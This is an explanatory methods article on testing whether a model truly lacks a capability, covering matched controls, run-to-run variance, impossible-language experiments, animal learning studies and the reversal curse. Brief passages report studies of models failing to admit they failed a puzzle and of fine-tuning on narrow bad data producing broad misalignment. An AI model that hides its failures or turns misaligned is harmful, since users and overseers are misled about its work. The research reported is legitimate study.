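Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used it to train small language models on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions, to find out what happens to behaviours that don't affect the reward. As a neutral test, they first used examples to teach the models to begin some answers with "Thanks for the question."

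In one version, the phrase appeared in half the examples, and nothing in the prompt indicated which half. The model used it in 49% of its answers before the reinforcement learning began. After 300 steps, that rate ranged from 0% to 90% across 20 runs of the same procedure. In the other version, every prompt ended with "Marker: A" or "Marker: B", and the phrase appeared in all the A examples and none of the B examples. The model then followed the rule at least 99.3% of the time in all 20 runs, and perfectly in 19 of them.

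A model that never wrote "Thanks for the question" after the first kind of training could obviously still write it. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because without a marker there is no correct rate for the phrase. But it shows that a behaviour can disappear because the training didn't specify when to use it. An evaluator should therefore give both behaviours an explicit cue and test each with and without its cue.

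The study mainly examined whether a model admits that it has failed a puzzle. Across 20 runs of the same procedure, the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the rate of admitting failure ranged from 26% to 90%, with a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. If two equally learnable behaviours each varied this much, the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Averaging five runs of each would reduce this to about 12 points, and averaging 20 would reduce it to about 6.

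Giving both behaviours the same random seed does not remove this variation. Feng and colleagues kept the seed fixed and changed only how the software divided each batch of examples for processing, which slightly alters the rounding. The rate of admitting failure then ranged from 19% to 85% over six runs. Small tests with Gemma and Phi models did not show the same spread, so an evaluator has to measure the variation for the model in question.

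### Controls that share everything but the content

In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) used a placebo, as in medicine, to test whether small code-writing models can learn to repair programs from information about their errors. İşcan trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on examples that paired programming tasks with the errors made on them, and trained a placebo adapter the same way but with the errors assigned to the wrong tasks. Every version of the model had four attempts at each task in a set it had previously failed.

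The model passed the public tests on 8 tasks with the real adapter, 8 without an adapter and 10 with the placebo. When İşcan put information about the errors in the prompt, the model passed on 10 of 40 tasks, compared with 12 when the prompt had the same form but lacked that information. Without these controls, the 8 or 10 newly solved tasks could have been mistaken for learning, although four more attempts were enough to produce them. In an earlier analysis, a different method seemed to gain 6 percentage points, but this gain also disappeared once every version had the same number of attempts.

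The evaluator can use the same idea to check whether success on the matched alternative came from training. They train another copy of the model on the alternative's examples with the answers shuffled. If that copy does just as well, the training did not teach the alternative. The model may have been able to do it already, or the test may contain a shortcut.

İşcan notes that the results do not show that the real and placebo versions are equally good. For the prompts, a rough calculation that treats the two sets of results as independent gives a 95% interval from 15 points better with the real content to 25 points worse, so the sample of 40 tasks can't rule out a useful effect.

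Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used matched controls in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* to study emergent misalignment, the finding that fine-tuning on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, can make a model misbehave on unrelated topics. For 12 of their 13 training sets, they built a control with the same prompts but harmless answers, and trained on it with the same settings and seed. Across eight open models, the controls produced almost no misalignment, so the prompts, the format and fine-tuning itself are unlikely to be the cause.

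Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and training set once. Their results on admitting failure suggest that training randomness could explain some differences between a model and its control, although they argue that the shared seed rules this out. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, because the controls stayed near zero across so many models and training sets, but it could explain differences between individual models. The harmless answers are also probably closer to what the models would have written anyway, so the control training may have changed the models less. Comparing the training loss at the first step would show whether one set of answers was more familiar to the models.

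### When there is nothing to reward

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally. Suppose a model succeeds at the alternative in one attempt in 10 and at the target in one attempt in 1,000, and each training step uses 32 attempts. The chance of at least one success in a step is 97% for the alternative (1 − 0.9³²) and 3% for the target (1 − 0.999³²). Even with the same number of steps, the target gets a useful signal about 30 times less often.

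Feng and colleagues observed the extreme case in experiments with programming tasks. Rewarding honest reports of failure could increase or restore them while the model still produced some, but once it produced none, there were no reports to reward.

An evaluator should count the rewarded attempts for each behaviour during training, especially in the early steps. If the target behaviour has far fewer than the alternative, a round of supervised demonstrations before reinforcement learning can make the model attempt it successfully more often. The alternative should get the same kind of round. If the target still almost never earns a reward, the evaluator can conclude only that the model did not find the behaviour by trial and error, not that it could not have learned it.

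### Settings, learning curves and budgets

Using identical hyperparameters for both behaviours can be unfair, because a learning rate that suits the alternative may be too high or too low for the target. The evaluator should instead try the same range and number of settings for each behaviour, choose the best for each on a separate set of examples, and then run the final test. If one setting in five would work for the target, a single try would succeed 20% of the time, but ten independent tries would succeed at least once 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

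The evaluator needs learning curves, which track performance on unseen examples during training, because a final score can't show whether the model had stopped improving. Plotting the training loss alongside them helps distinguish several kinds of failure.

| Training loss on the target | Performance on unseen target examples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Still falling | Still rising | Training stopped too early |
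| Close to zero | No better than before training | The model memorised the examples or learned a shortcut, so it needs more varied examples |
| Hardly changes | No better than before training | The settings are unsuitable or the software has a fault |
| Levels off | Levels off at a low value in every run | Bounded inability, if the other checks are sound |

The target behaviour may take longer to learn, so it should get several times as many training examples as the alternative needed. If the model reaches 95% on the alternative after 400 examples, the evaluator can train it on 800, 1,600, 3,200 and 6,400 examples of the target. These should be new examples, because repeating the old ones mainly encourages memorisation. Training the alternative for just as long in one run can also check whether long training damages the model.

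The multiple should be large enough to cover delays that have nothing to do with capability. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on scrambled English and found that a modified optimiser got as far in 200 steps as the standard one did in 500. Since changing the optimiser can make a 2.5-fold difference, doubling the target's training is not enough, and a multiple of ten or more is safer where feasible. Even then, a flat curve may rise later, as it does in the small networks that learn modular arithmetic long after memorising their examples. The result should therefore state the multiple, for example, "The model did not learn the target with 16 times the examples that were enough for the alternative."

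### The dispute over impossible languages

In 2023, Noam Chomsky and two co-authors argued that language models learn languages that are impossible for humans as easily as they learn real ones. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch on English and on systematically altered versions of it, with five runs for each language. Some versions shuffled or reversed the words. Others moved the marker showing whether a verb is singular or plural to four words or tokens after the verb.

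They measured learning by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model predicts text as well as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. English had lower perplexity than the shuffled versions throughout training. The reversed versions were much closer in perplexity to their control, and the differences for the moved markers were "quite minimal". In a more specific test, GPT-2 learned to predict the moved markers in the right places, though less strongly than markers next to the verb. These results are evidence against the claim that all these languages are equally easy to learn, but they do not show that GPT-2 cannot learn the counting rule.

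Jia and colleagues later trained several models on the same kinds of language. The figures below show how much higher the perplexity was than for the matching control.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | Qwen2.5 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random word order for every sentence | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| One fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
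| Even-numbered tokens first, then odd | 30.3% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

Random shuffles don't belong in a test of inability. A model's expected loss on new text is *H* + *D*, where *H* is the entropy of the language, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect learner, and *D* is the loss due to imperfect learning. A sentence of five different words has 120 possible orders, and no learner can predict which one a random shuffle will produce. Shuffling therefore raises *H*, so even a perfect learner would have higher perplexity. A reversal or a fixed shuffle can be undone, so it leaves the entropy of each sentence unchanged.

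The problem with fixed shuffles is that the model has to learn a separate arbitrary order for every sentence length, as Bowers and Mitchell (2025) point out in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*. They argue that this complexity makes the languages harder to learn, and that models' success on several other impossible languages supports Chomsky.

Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, correctly objects that the pair with the markers does not isolate counting. The marker comes right after the verb in the control and four words later in the altered language, so the pair changes both whether the rule involves counting and whether the marker is separated from the verb. Distance alone might make learning harder. A better control would also separate the marker from the verb but place it according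 to the structure of the sentence, for example after the verb's object.

#### What the follow-up studies found

In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) extended the experiment to nine languages and six alterations. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in only 28 of 54 pairs, about what chance would produce. The result varied with the alteration, as the real language did better in eight of nine pairs for swaps of neighbouring words but in only two of nine for full reversal. The computing time they report suggests that they ran each language only once. They used a different tokeniser from Kallini and colleagues and, unlike them, did not raise the learning rate gradually at the start. They admit that such choices could reverse the results.

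By contrast, *Anything Goes?* (2025) reports that GPT-2 learned real languages better than their own altered versions in most settings, although some altered languages were easier to learn than other real languages. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports the largest gap, with a final loss of 0.83 for natural language and 1.81 for a reversed version. If the losses are in the usual units, the reversed version had about 2.7 times the perplexity, whereas Jia and colleagues found that full reversal raised GPT-2's perplexity by only 1.1%. That study had one run per language, and it warns that variation within a run cannot substitute for variation between runs. Such different results for similar alterations suggest that the training set-up matters a great deal.

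The gap seems smaller in larger models, but the comparison by Jia and colleagues does not match the models' prior exposure to text. GPT-2 had seen little text, while the Llama and Qwen models had already trained on trillions of tokens. Size alone also explains the figures poorly. The smallest Qwen model had a smaller gap than the much larger Llama model for every alteration in the table, and for the fixed shuffle the gap stayed at about 22% from the 0.5-billion to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Jia and colleagues also report that, with their modified optimiser, the model did better on some altered languages than on natural ones. But they give natural-language results only for the standard optimiser, so the comparison is unfair to natural language.

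Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) matched the altered and unaltered texts more carefully in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* They changed one word-order rule at a time in English and Japanese, so that a general preference for one language's word order would not decide the result, and preprocessed the unaltered text in the same way. Models often learned the altered languages more slowly but ended with similar performance on some measures. The altered text still contained more errors because software had to find the words to swap. For one English rule, only 59% of the swaps that people checked were correct.

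In *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026), McInnerney, Storks and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that slower learning is not inability. They trained new GPT-2 models on artificial languages with six symbols. In the control languages, symbols that help predict one another are close together. In the target languages, the same sequences are interleaved, so the most recent symbols don't help predict the next one. The target sentences are rearrangements of the control sentences, so the entropy is the same and the best possible loss is known.

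They trained eight pairs with increasing degrees of interleaving, using three seeds for each language. Every model ended within 1% of the best possible loss, but the models learning the interleaved languages fell far behind during the first 5,000 steps, and the delay generally grew with the degree of interleaving. An evaluator who stopped training early in that period would have seen models succeed on the alternative and fail on the target, and might have reported an inability that more training would have disproved.

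McInnerney and colleagues caution that their languages are very simple and that interleaving also makes the dependencies cross one another. Their result shows that learning speed can differ greatly and repeatably without any difference in what the model eventually learns, though it does not show that GPT-2 can learn every altered form of English. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), which shares two authors with the 2024 study, argues that the useful question is now what the pattern of successes and failures reveals about how models learn, rather than whether they can learn impossible languages.

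### Signs that the match has failed

Any of the following is a reason to repair the training before drawing a conclusion about the target:

- Each behaviour has only one run, or runs of the same behaviour differ as much as the two behaviours do.
- The training loss falls for only one behaviour.
- Performance on the target is still rising when training stops.
- The target had no more training than the alternative needed.
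- The model was already better at the alternative before training.
- The evaluator tuned the settings on the alternative and reused them for the target.
- The target earned few or no rewards in the early steps of reinforcement learning.
- A copy trained on shuffled answers does as well on the alternative as the properly trained copy.
- A person who reads the target examples can't tell when the behaviour is wanted.
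- The software cut off, filtered out or garbled more of the target's examples.
- A perfect learner would score worse on the target than on the alternative.
- The gap disappears with another optimiser, learning rate or numerical precision.

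## Checking that the alternative is not simply easier

The main objection to minimal-pair controls is that the matched alternative may be easier than the target. A model that is weak in general would then pass the alternative and fail the target, and the result would look like a specific inability. Carefully matching the training and test conditions does not answer this objection, because equal training does not make two behaviours equally difficult.

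### Tamarins and syllable patterns

Fitch and Hauser (2004) tested whether cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, can learn a kind of rule that human grammar requires. They played the monkeys strings of meaningless syllables, in which a woman spoke the A syllables and a man the B syllables. In alternating strings the voices took turns (ABAB or ABABAB). In matched-count strings all the A syllables came first, followed by the same number of B syllables (AABB or AAABBB). A device with a fixed amount of memory can check alternating strings of any length, because it only has to store the last syllable. A device needs memory that can grow to check matched-count strings of any length, because it has to count the A syllables.

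Fitch and Hauser reasoned that monkeys could fail to learn the target rule, matched-count, for "myriad reasons", so they used the alternating rule as a matched alternative. For 20 minutes one evening, ten monkeys repeatedly heard 60 alternating strings and ten others heard 60 matched-count strings. The next morning, after a two-minute reminder, every monkey heard the same eight new strings, four of each kind. Because monkeys tend to look when a sound breaks a familiar pattern, observers who did not know which string was playing scored from video whether each monkey looked towards the loudspeaker.

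The monkeys that had heard alternating strings looked at 72% of the strings that broke their rule and 34% of those that followed it (p = 0.007). The monkeys that had heard matched-count strings looked at 29% and 31%, so they showed no sign of having learned the rule. Fitch and Hauser also checked whether the monkeys had trouble only with runs of three syllables in the same voice, but the pattern was the same for four-syllable strings alone.

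The two tasks shared their syllables, voices, lengths and test strings, which rules out many explanations, but the design doesn't show that the two rules are equally hard to learn. Undergraduates who heard the same strings for under three minutes scored 93% on the alternating rule and 85% on the matched-count rule, which suggests the matched-count rule is somewhat harder even for people.

The figures are also consistent with both groups having learned equally well. Suppose that breaking the rule raises looking by *x* percentage points in both groups, and that matched-count strings attract *y* points more looking than alternating ones, whatever the monkey has heard before. For the monkeys trained on alternating strings, the two effects add, so *x* + *y* = 38. For the other group, they oppose each other, so *x* − *y* = −2. These equations give *x* = 18 and *y* = 20. Playing the test strings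 to monkeys that had heard neither kind before would show whether such a preference exists.

Other objections concern what the test measured. Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020), in *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, point out that each noun in a nested sentence belongs with a particular verb, whereas in this test any B syllable could follow any A syllable. In later experiments with paired syllables, people did not notice when the pairs were in the wrong order, so they had probably counted the syllables or listened for the change of voice. *Lessons learned in animal acoustic cognition through comparisons with humans* adds that tamarins have a small repertoire of calls, that they heard another species' sounds, and that they might have learned the rule with explicit training. An independent replication would also be useful because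 the US Office of Research Integrity found in 2012 that Hauser had fabricated data in a 2002 study of rule learning in tamarins, although that finding did not concern the 2004 experiment.

### More complex sequences after longer training

If the matched-count rule is merely harder, animals should learn it with more training. In *Recursive syntactic pattern learning by songbirds*, Gentner, Fenn and colleagues (2006) rewarded starlings for responding to one kind of string and not to the other, using strings built from two types of sound in starling song, rattles and warbles. Nine of the eleven birds learned to tell AABB from ABAB, after about 30,000 trials on average. The four birds tested further also sorted new strings correctly, including ones with three or four sounds of each type, and treated strings with unequal numbers, such as AAAB, differently from matched ones.

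It is less clear what the starlings had learned. In *Simple rules can explain discrimination of putative recursive syntactic structures*, Van Heijningen, de Visser and colleagues (2009) trained eight zebra finches on a similar task, and all of them learned it. When the strings kept their order but used new types of sound, seven of the eight had to start learning again. The eighth still succeeded, but its responses to further test strings fitted a simpler rule than matching the counts. Gentner and colleagues had not tried new types of sound, so the starlings may also have learned what particular combinations of rattles and warbles sound like.

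Macaques have given stronger evidence. In *Production of Supra-regular Spatial Sequences by Macaque Monkeys*, Jiang, Long and colleagues (2018) showed two monkeys a series of dots flashing at different places on a screen, and rewarded them for touching the places in reverse order. A monkey that saw ABC had to produce CBA, so each touch had to match a particular dot. Both monkeys learned this for series of two and three dots, then succeeded with new series, longer series and new layouts. They needed 10,000 to 25,000 training trials to get around 60% of four-dot series right. Most five- and six-year-old children learned the task after five demonstrations.

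Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, doubt that animals learn grammatical rules in such experiments. They propose that each item leaves a memory trace that fades within seconds to minutes, and that the animal responds to the strength of the traces without storing the exact order. This might also explain the macaques' success, since touching the places in order from the strongest trace to the weakest would reverse the sequence.

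These studies show that failure after two evenings or two thousand trials would have been misleading in other species, but none of them trained tamarins, so they can't show what a tamarin would do after 30,000 trials. Fitch and Hauser's result supports the claim that tamarins did not pick up the matched-count rule from brief listening, but it doesn't establish whether the rule's structure or its difficulty was the reason.

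### The crossed design

A crossed design compares two behaviours under two conditions, or in two models, and looks for a reversal. Garcia and Koelling (1966) used one in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* to study what rats learn to avoid. Each time a thirsty rat licked a spout, it tasted water sweetened with saccharin and set off a light and a noise at the same moment. Garcia and Koelling made some rats ill with a toxin or X-rays, and gave others an electric shock to the feet. After several such sessions, they tested each cue separately.

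| Cue | Rats made ill | Rats given shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Sweet taste | Strong avoidance | Much weaker avoidance |
| Light and noise | Much weaker avoidance | Strong avoidance |

The reversal excludes explanations based on a weak cue or a weak punishment:

1. If taste were simply the stronger cue, rats would avoid it more than the light and noise after either punishment. The rats given shocks did the opposite.
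2. If illness were simply the stronger punishment, rats would avoid both cues more after illness. They avoided the light and noise more after shock.
3. Combining the two explanations does not help. Suppose avoidance depends only on the strength of the cue, *c*, and the strength of the punishment, and rises with each. The ill rats' behaviour then requires *c*(taste) > *c*(light and noise), and that of the rats given shocks requires *c*(light and noise) > *c*(taste). Both can't be true.

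The third step does not depend on how avoidance rises with strength, or on the scale used to measure it. It also addresses the possibility that a rat is a slow learner in general, because such a rat would learn slowly about both cues.

If the target behaviour is avoiding the taste after shock, each part of it has its own positive control. Rats that were made ill learned to avoid the taste, so rats can detect it and learn about it. Shock taught rats to avoid the light and noise, so it was strong enough to produce learning, but it did not teach them to avoid the taste. The tamarin experiment has no condition in which the monkeys learn the matched-count rule and fail to learn the alternating one, so a difference in difficulty can explain its result.

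The reversal is essential because, if the rats had avoided the taste more after both punishments, with a smaller gap after shock, a floor or ceiling in the measurements could have produced the smaller gap.

### How later experiments answered the critics

The original experiment had no control groups, as Domjan (2015) points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*. Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland explained in 1976 that without control groups, the crossed pattern could appear even if the rats had not connected a cue with what followed it. Shock might make rats wary of any light or noise, and illness might make them wary of any taste.

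Domjan and Van Miller found in 1981 that both effects exist but are brief. Rats avoided an unfamiliar light or noise immediately after a shock, but not five minutes later. They avoided an unfamiliar taste 35 minutes after an injection that made them ill, but not six hours later.

The same researchers then designed an experiment whose results these effects could not explain. They exposed each rat once to either a light or a taste, followed by illness, shock or a harmless injection, which made six groups. The next day, they shocked the rats that had been ill and made those that had been shocked ill, so every punished rat had experienced both. They tested the rats four days later, long after any general wariness should have passed. Rats almost completely stopped drinking if the light had come before shock or the taste before illness. The other two combinations produced no sign of learning.

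Another objection was that the taste and the noise competed, because Garcia and Koelling had presented them together. Ill rats might have learned about the taste and ignored the noise as redundant. In *A comparison of learned aversions to gustatory and exteroceptive cues in rats*, Larsen and Hyde (1977) made only one cue informative for each rat. Twelve rats heard clicks while drinking on the ten days when illness followed but not on the ten safe days, while the taste stayed the same. For 12 others, the taste signalled illness and the clicks were uninformative. The taste groups learned quickly, but the sound groups showed no learning in 20 sessions. Larsen and Hyde noted that the rats might have learned eventually, so they claimed only an inability to learn within the sessions tested. Their experiment also had no shock condition, which makes it a one-way contrast that would not by itself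 show that the clicks were a strong enough cue.

Shock is also sudden, while illness builds up slowly. Garcia reports in *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe* (1981) that several researchers varied the place, timing and intensity of the shocks to imitate illness, and the selective pattern remained. Adult rats might also have learned from ordinary life that food can make them ill and that sights and sounds cannot. Domjan's group therefore tested five-day-old and then one-day-old rats. The pups' eyes and ears had not opened, so the group used the feel of a cardboard surface instead of light and noise. The pups showed the same crossed pattern.

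These replies are convincing, though most come from one laboratory, and Domjan counts fewer than a dozen studies with all four combinations. However, Garcia notes that rats can learn to use flavour to avoid shock, and according to Domjan they do so under very different conditions from those in the crossed experiments. So even a well-controlled reversal shows only that a combination is unusually hard to learn under a given procedure, not that it is impossible.

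### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, have had a similar debate. A patient who fails one task and passes another shows a single dissociation. After brain surgery, for example, Henry Molaison could repeat a short list of digits but formed almost no lasting memories of new events. This might mean that short-term and long-term memory depend on different mechanisms, or that lasting memories are harder to form and any serious damage affects them first.

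The second explanation became less plausible around 1970, when Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described a patient known as K.F., who could reliably repeat only one or two digits but had roughly normal long-term memory. If long-term memory were the harder task, K.F. should have done badly at it too. The two patients show a double dissociation, which is equivalent to a crossed design with patients in place of punishments.

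A double dissociation does not prove that two abilities have separate mechanisms. In 1995 David Plaut damaged an artificial neural network that read words. Damage in one place mainly affected abstract words and damage in another mainly affected concrete ones, although the network had no separate part for either kind. But an evaluator usually needs to show only that general weakness does not explain the failure, and Plaut's result doesn't undermine that conclusion.

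A more practical concern is that chance and selection can produce a reversal. An evaluator who runs two noisy tests on 50 models will probably find a pair in which one model does better on the first test and the other does better on the second. The evaluator should therefore repeat both tests on those two models before treating the reversal as real.

### How unequal tests produce a false deficit

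The psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman described a related problem in 1973. Researchers were looking for specific deficits in people with schizophrenia, who did worse than others on most cognitive tests. The Chapmans pointed out that tests differ in how well they separate strong from weak performers, depending on their difficulty and reliability (how consistently they measure an ability). A group that is weaker overall will show its largest gap on the test that separates people best, even if it is equally weak in every ability tested.

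In a standard formula from test theory, a model with general ability *a* succeeds at a task of difficulty *d* with probability 1/(1 + e^(*d* − *a*)), so it succeeds half the time when ability equals difficulty. The two models in this example have no abilities or weaknesses besides *a*.

| Model | Alternative (*d* = −3) | Target (*d* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model (*a* = 5) | 99.97% | 95.3% |
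| Weaker model (*a* = 0) | 95.3% | 11.9% |

The weaker model appears to have mastered the alternative but to lack the target capability. The alternative is so easy that it hides the large difference in ability between the two models. But the formula can't produce a reversal, because the model with the higher *a* does better on every task.

Unequal reliability can do the same. Suppose two models answer the same yes-or-no questions, and one gets 90% right and the other 60%. If a faulty grader marks half of the answers at random, the scores become 70% (half of 90% plus half of 50%) and 55%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 15. If the evaluator used the sound grader for the target and the faulty one for the alternative, the weaker model would seem to have a special problem with the target.

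The Chapmans recommended matching the two tests for difficulty and reliability in a comparison group before looking for a specific deficit. An evaluator can use other models as the comparison group, choosing target and alternative questions on which those models have similar average scores, a similar spread of scores and similar consistency when the questions are repeated.

### Using alternatives of graded difficulty

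A crossed design is often unavailable because no condition or model produces the reverse pattern. The evaluator can then use several alternatives instead of one, some easier than the target and some harder. If the model passes a harder alternative but fails the target, general weakness is no longer a good explanation for the failure.

The series can extend the earlier example, in which a vision-language model judges whether a square is inside a ring. In the invented figures below, "yes" is the right answer for a third of the pictures, so a model that always answers "no" scores 67%. The reference models are other models the evaluator uses to measure difficulty.

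| Relation | Reference models | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| To the left of | 95% | 94% | 89% |
| Inside (target) | 90% | 67% | 76% |
| Touching | 85% | 84% | 71% |
| Nearer to the ring than to the picture's edge | 80% | 79% | 68% |

On the target relation, "inside", Model P does no better than it would by always answering "no", but it nearly matches the reference models on two harder relations. Model Q gets steadily worse as the relations get harder, so we would expect its poor score on "inside" from a weaker model. If "above" had been the only alternative, both models would have seemed to have a specific problem with "inside".

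The evaluator has to measure difficulty without using the tested model's results. Otherwise the target would count as hard just because the model failed it. Possible measures include other models' scores, the number of examples those models need to learn each task, and people's accuracy or response times. But a task that is easy for people may be hard for models, and if the other models all share the tested model's gap, the evaluator will mistake that gap for general difficulty.

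Theoretical complexity is also a poor guide to how hard a task is to learn. Jiang and colleagues trained their macaques to copy a series (ABC, then ABC) as well as to reverse it. In formal grammar theory, copying belongs to a more complex class than reversing. But many birds and primates can repeat a sequence, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that imitation may be a basic ability in several species. An evaluator who relied on the theory would have treated copying as the harder alternative without evidence that it was harder for monkeys.

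The extra difficulty of a harder alternative should also not come from an added auxiliary demand, such as the reading that a word problem adds to a sum. For the tamarins, suitable alternatives might be repeating patterns such as AABAAB, which a device with fixed memory can check. If tamarins learned patterns of this kind that people or other animals found harder than AABB, difficulty would be a much less likely explanation of their failure.

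### Comparing with a second model that passes both

A second model that passes both tasks shows that the target is learnable from the examples and that the grader can recognise success. The six-year-olds served this purpose in the chimpanzee study, as did the undergraduates in Fitch and Hauser's, although the students judged whether strings were the same or different while the monkeys only had to look. But a second model's success on both tasks doesn't show that they are equally hard. In the calculation above, for example, the stronger model passes both, and the weaker one fails the target even though it has no specific inability.

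The comparison is more informative if the second model is no better than the first at the alternative. Ferrigno and colleagues' study comes close to meeting this condition. Three rhesus monkeys and a group of children aged three and four learned to touch brackets on a screen in two nested orders, { ( ) } and { [ ] }. They then saw a new combination of the two inner pairs and received a reward whatever order they chose. A participant who had learned the nested structure would choose an order such as ( [ ] ), while one who had learned only that opening brackets come before closing ones would choose crossed orders such as ( [ ) ] just as often.

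| Result | Children | Monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the trained orders during testing | 60% | 68% |
| Nested orders on the new combination | 217 of 500 | 47 of 180 |
| Crossed orders on the new combination | 84 of 500 | 50 of 180 |

The monkeys did better than the children on the trained orders, so a general weakness at learning sequences does not explain why they failed to prefer nested orders. The failure was not a lasting inability either, because after learning two more nested lists, the monkeys produced 49 nested and 19 crossed orders in 200 trials with another new combination. Two of the three preferred nested orders, while the third mostly completed one pair before starting the other.

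A flaw in the materials may have helped the monkeys, because all the closing brackets had a border. The psychologist Arnaud Rey told Scientific American that animals could have learned to leave bordered symbols until last. If they also remembered which closing bracket had followed each opening bracket in training, they would produce nested orders without understanding the structure. Lind and Jon-And make the same criticism of *Recursive sequence generation in crows* (Liao, Brecht and colleagues, 2022), in which two crows produced 80 nested and 38 crossed orders in 212 trials after only two training lists. Ferrigno and colleagues later tested the monkeys with brackets they had never seen, which rules out remembered pairs. But only one of the three monkeys clearly preferred nested orders in the first trials of each new list, when order was not rewarded.

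An evaluator who compares two models should therefore choose a second model that scores about the same as the first on the whole series of alternatives. If the second model passes the target after the same training, the first model's failure is specific to the target. The evaluator should then give the first model more varied examples, because the monkeys' failure disappeared after just two more lists.

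## A worked case: facts a model can use in one form but not another

Two lines of research on language models show how these checks work together. In both, researchers fine-tune a model on invented facts and then ask for them in a form that was absent from the training data. One tests whether the model can reverse a fact, and the other tests whether it can combine two facts. Early models failed almost completely at both, which some researchers took as a sign of a basic limit. Later experiments reproduced the failures under the original conditions but contradicted several of the broader conclusions.

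### The reversal curse

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?" In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models generalise this way. They found that a model trained on "A is B" fails when a question gives B and asks for A.

GPT-4 invented people and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. These facts were divided at random into three groups of 30. In the first group, the name always came before the description in training. In the second, the description always came first. Facts in the third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to show the model that facts can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases for each order used, which made 3,600 training examples in total. The test questions used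 new wordings.

They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of four sizes on all three groups together. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Order in training | Given the name, asked for the description | Given the description, asked for the name |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 0.1% | 96.7% |

This is a crossed design. If the description-first facts were easier to learn, the model would have answered both questions better for those facts. If names were easier to produce than descriptions, it would have done better at naming after both kinds of training.

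The questions that ask for a name form the closest pair. The target behaviour is naming a person after name-first training, and the matched alternative is naming a person after description-first training. The model, training run, question and scoring are the same, and only the order of the training sentences differs. The model scored 96.7% after description-first training, so it understood the question and could produce an invented name. It scored 50.0% when asked for descriptions after name-first training, so it had learned at least half of those facts, and probably more, because a description is harder to match word for word than a name.

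The facts also suited the test. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the random pairing of names and descriptions avoided overlap with the models' original training, and each description belonged to only one person. Uniqueness matters because swapping A and B does not always produce a valid question, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. If a model learns only that Daphne Barrington is a director, its failure to name her when asked for a director is not a failure of reversal. An evaluator should check that the training facts determine the answer to the target question.

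#### Looking for partial knowledge

A model that scores zero accuracy may still have learned an association too weak to produce the answer. Berglund and colleagues therefore gave the models a description and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data. They did this in 12 training runs, three for each model size, and found no significant difference in any of them. In one run of the largest model, for example, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the random one.

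They also tried 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size on the smallest GPT-3 model and 12 on Llama-7B, but accuracy on reversed questions stayed near zero in all of them. Increasing the training set to 40,000 examples did not help either. After training on this larger set, the smallest GPT-3 model named 99.9% of the people from the description-first group and none from the name-first group.

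The models did much better when the fact was in the prompt. Given a statement, a question that reversed it and three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size scored 100%, except that the smallest scored 96.67% in one direction. The models could therefore reverse a statement in the prompt, but they failed to retrieve a fact from their weights in the opposite direction.

### Why the celebrity questions are a weaker pair

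Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people, without fine-tuning. They asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered 79% of the time, yielding 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave it the parent and asked for a child, it named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, GPT-4 named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but did not name Tom Cruise as her son.

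This looks like the same failure, but several other differences could explain it:

- GPT-4 had probably seen many more texts that go from the celebrity to the parent than from the parent to the celebrity.
- GPT-4 itself supplied the list of parents. The pairs therefore include only cases in which it had answered the first question, so its score on that question is 100% by construction.
- GPT-4's developers may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals, which would affect questions about parents more than questions about celebrities.

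To check the last explanation, Berglund and colleagues tested Llama models without such training and found a similar gap. They did not know what was in the training data, so they could not rule out unequal exposure. They call their conclusions from this test tentative. An evaluator with access to a model's training data could count how often each fact appears in each order, then compare the model's performance on the two orders using facts that appear equally often in both.

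### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

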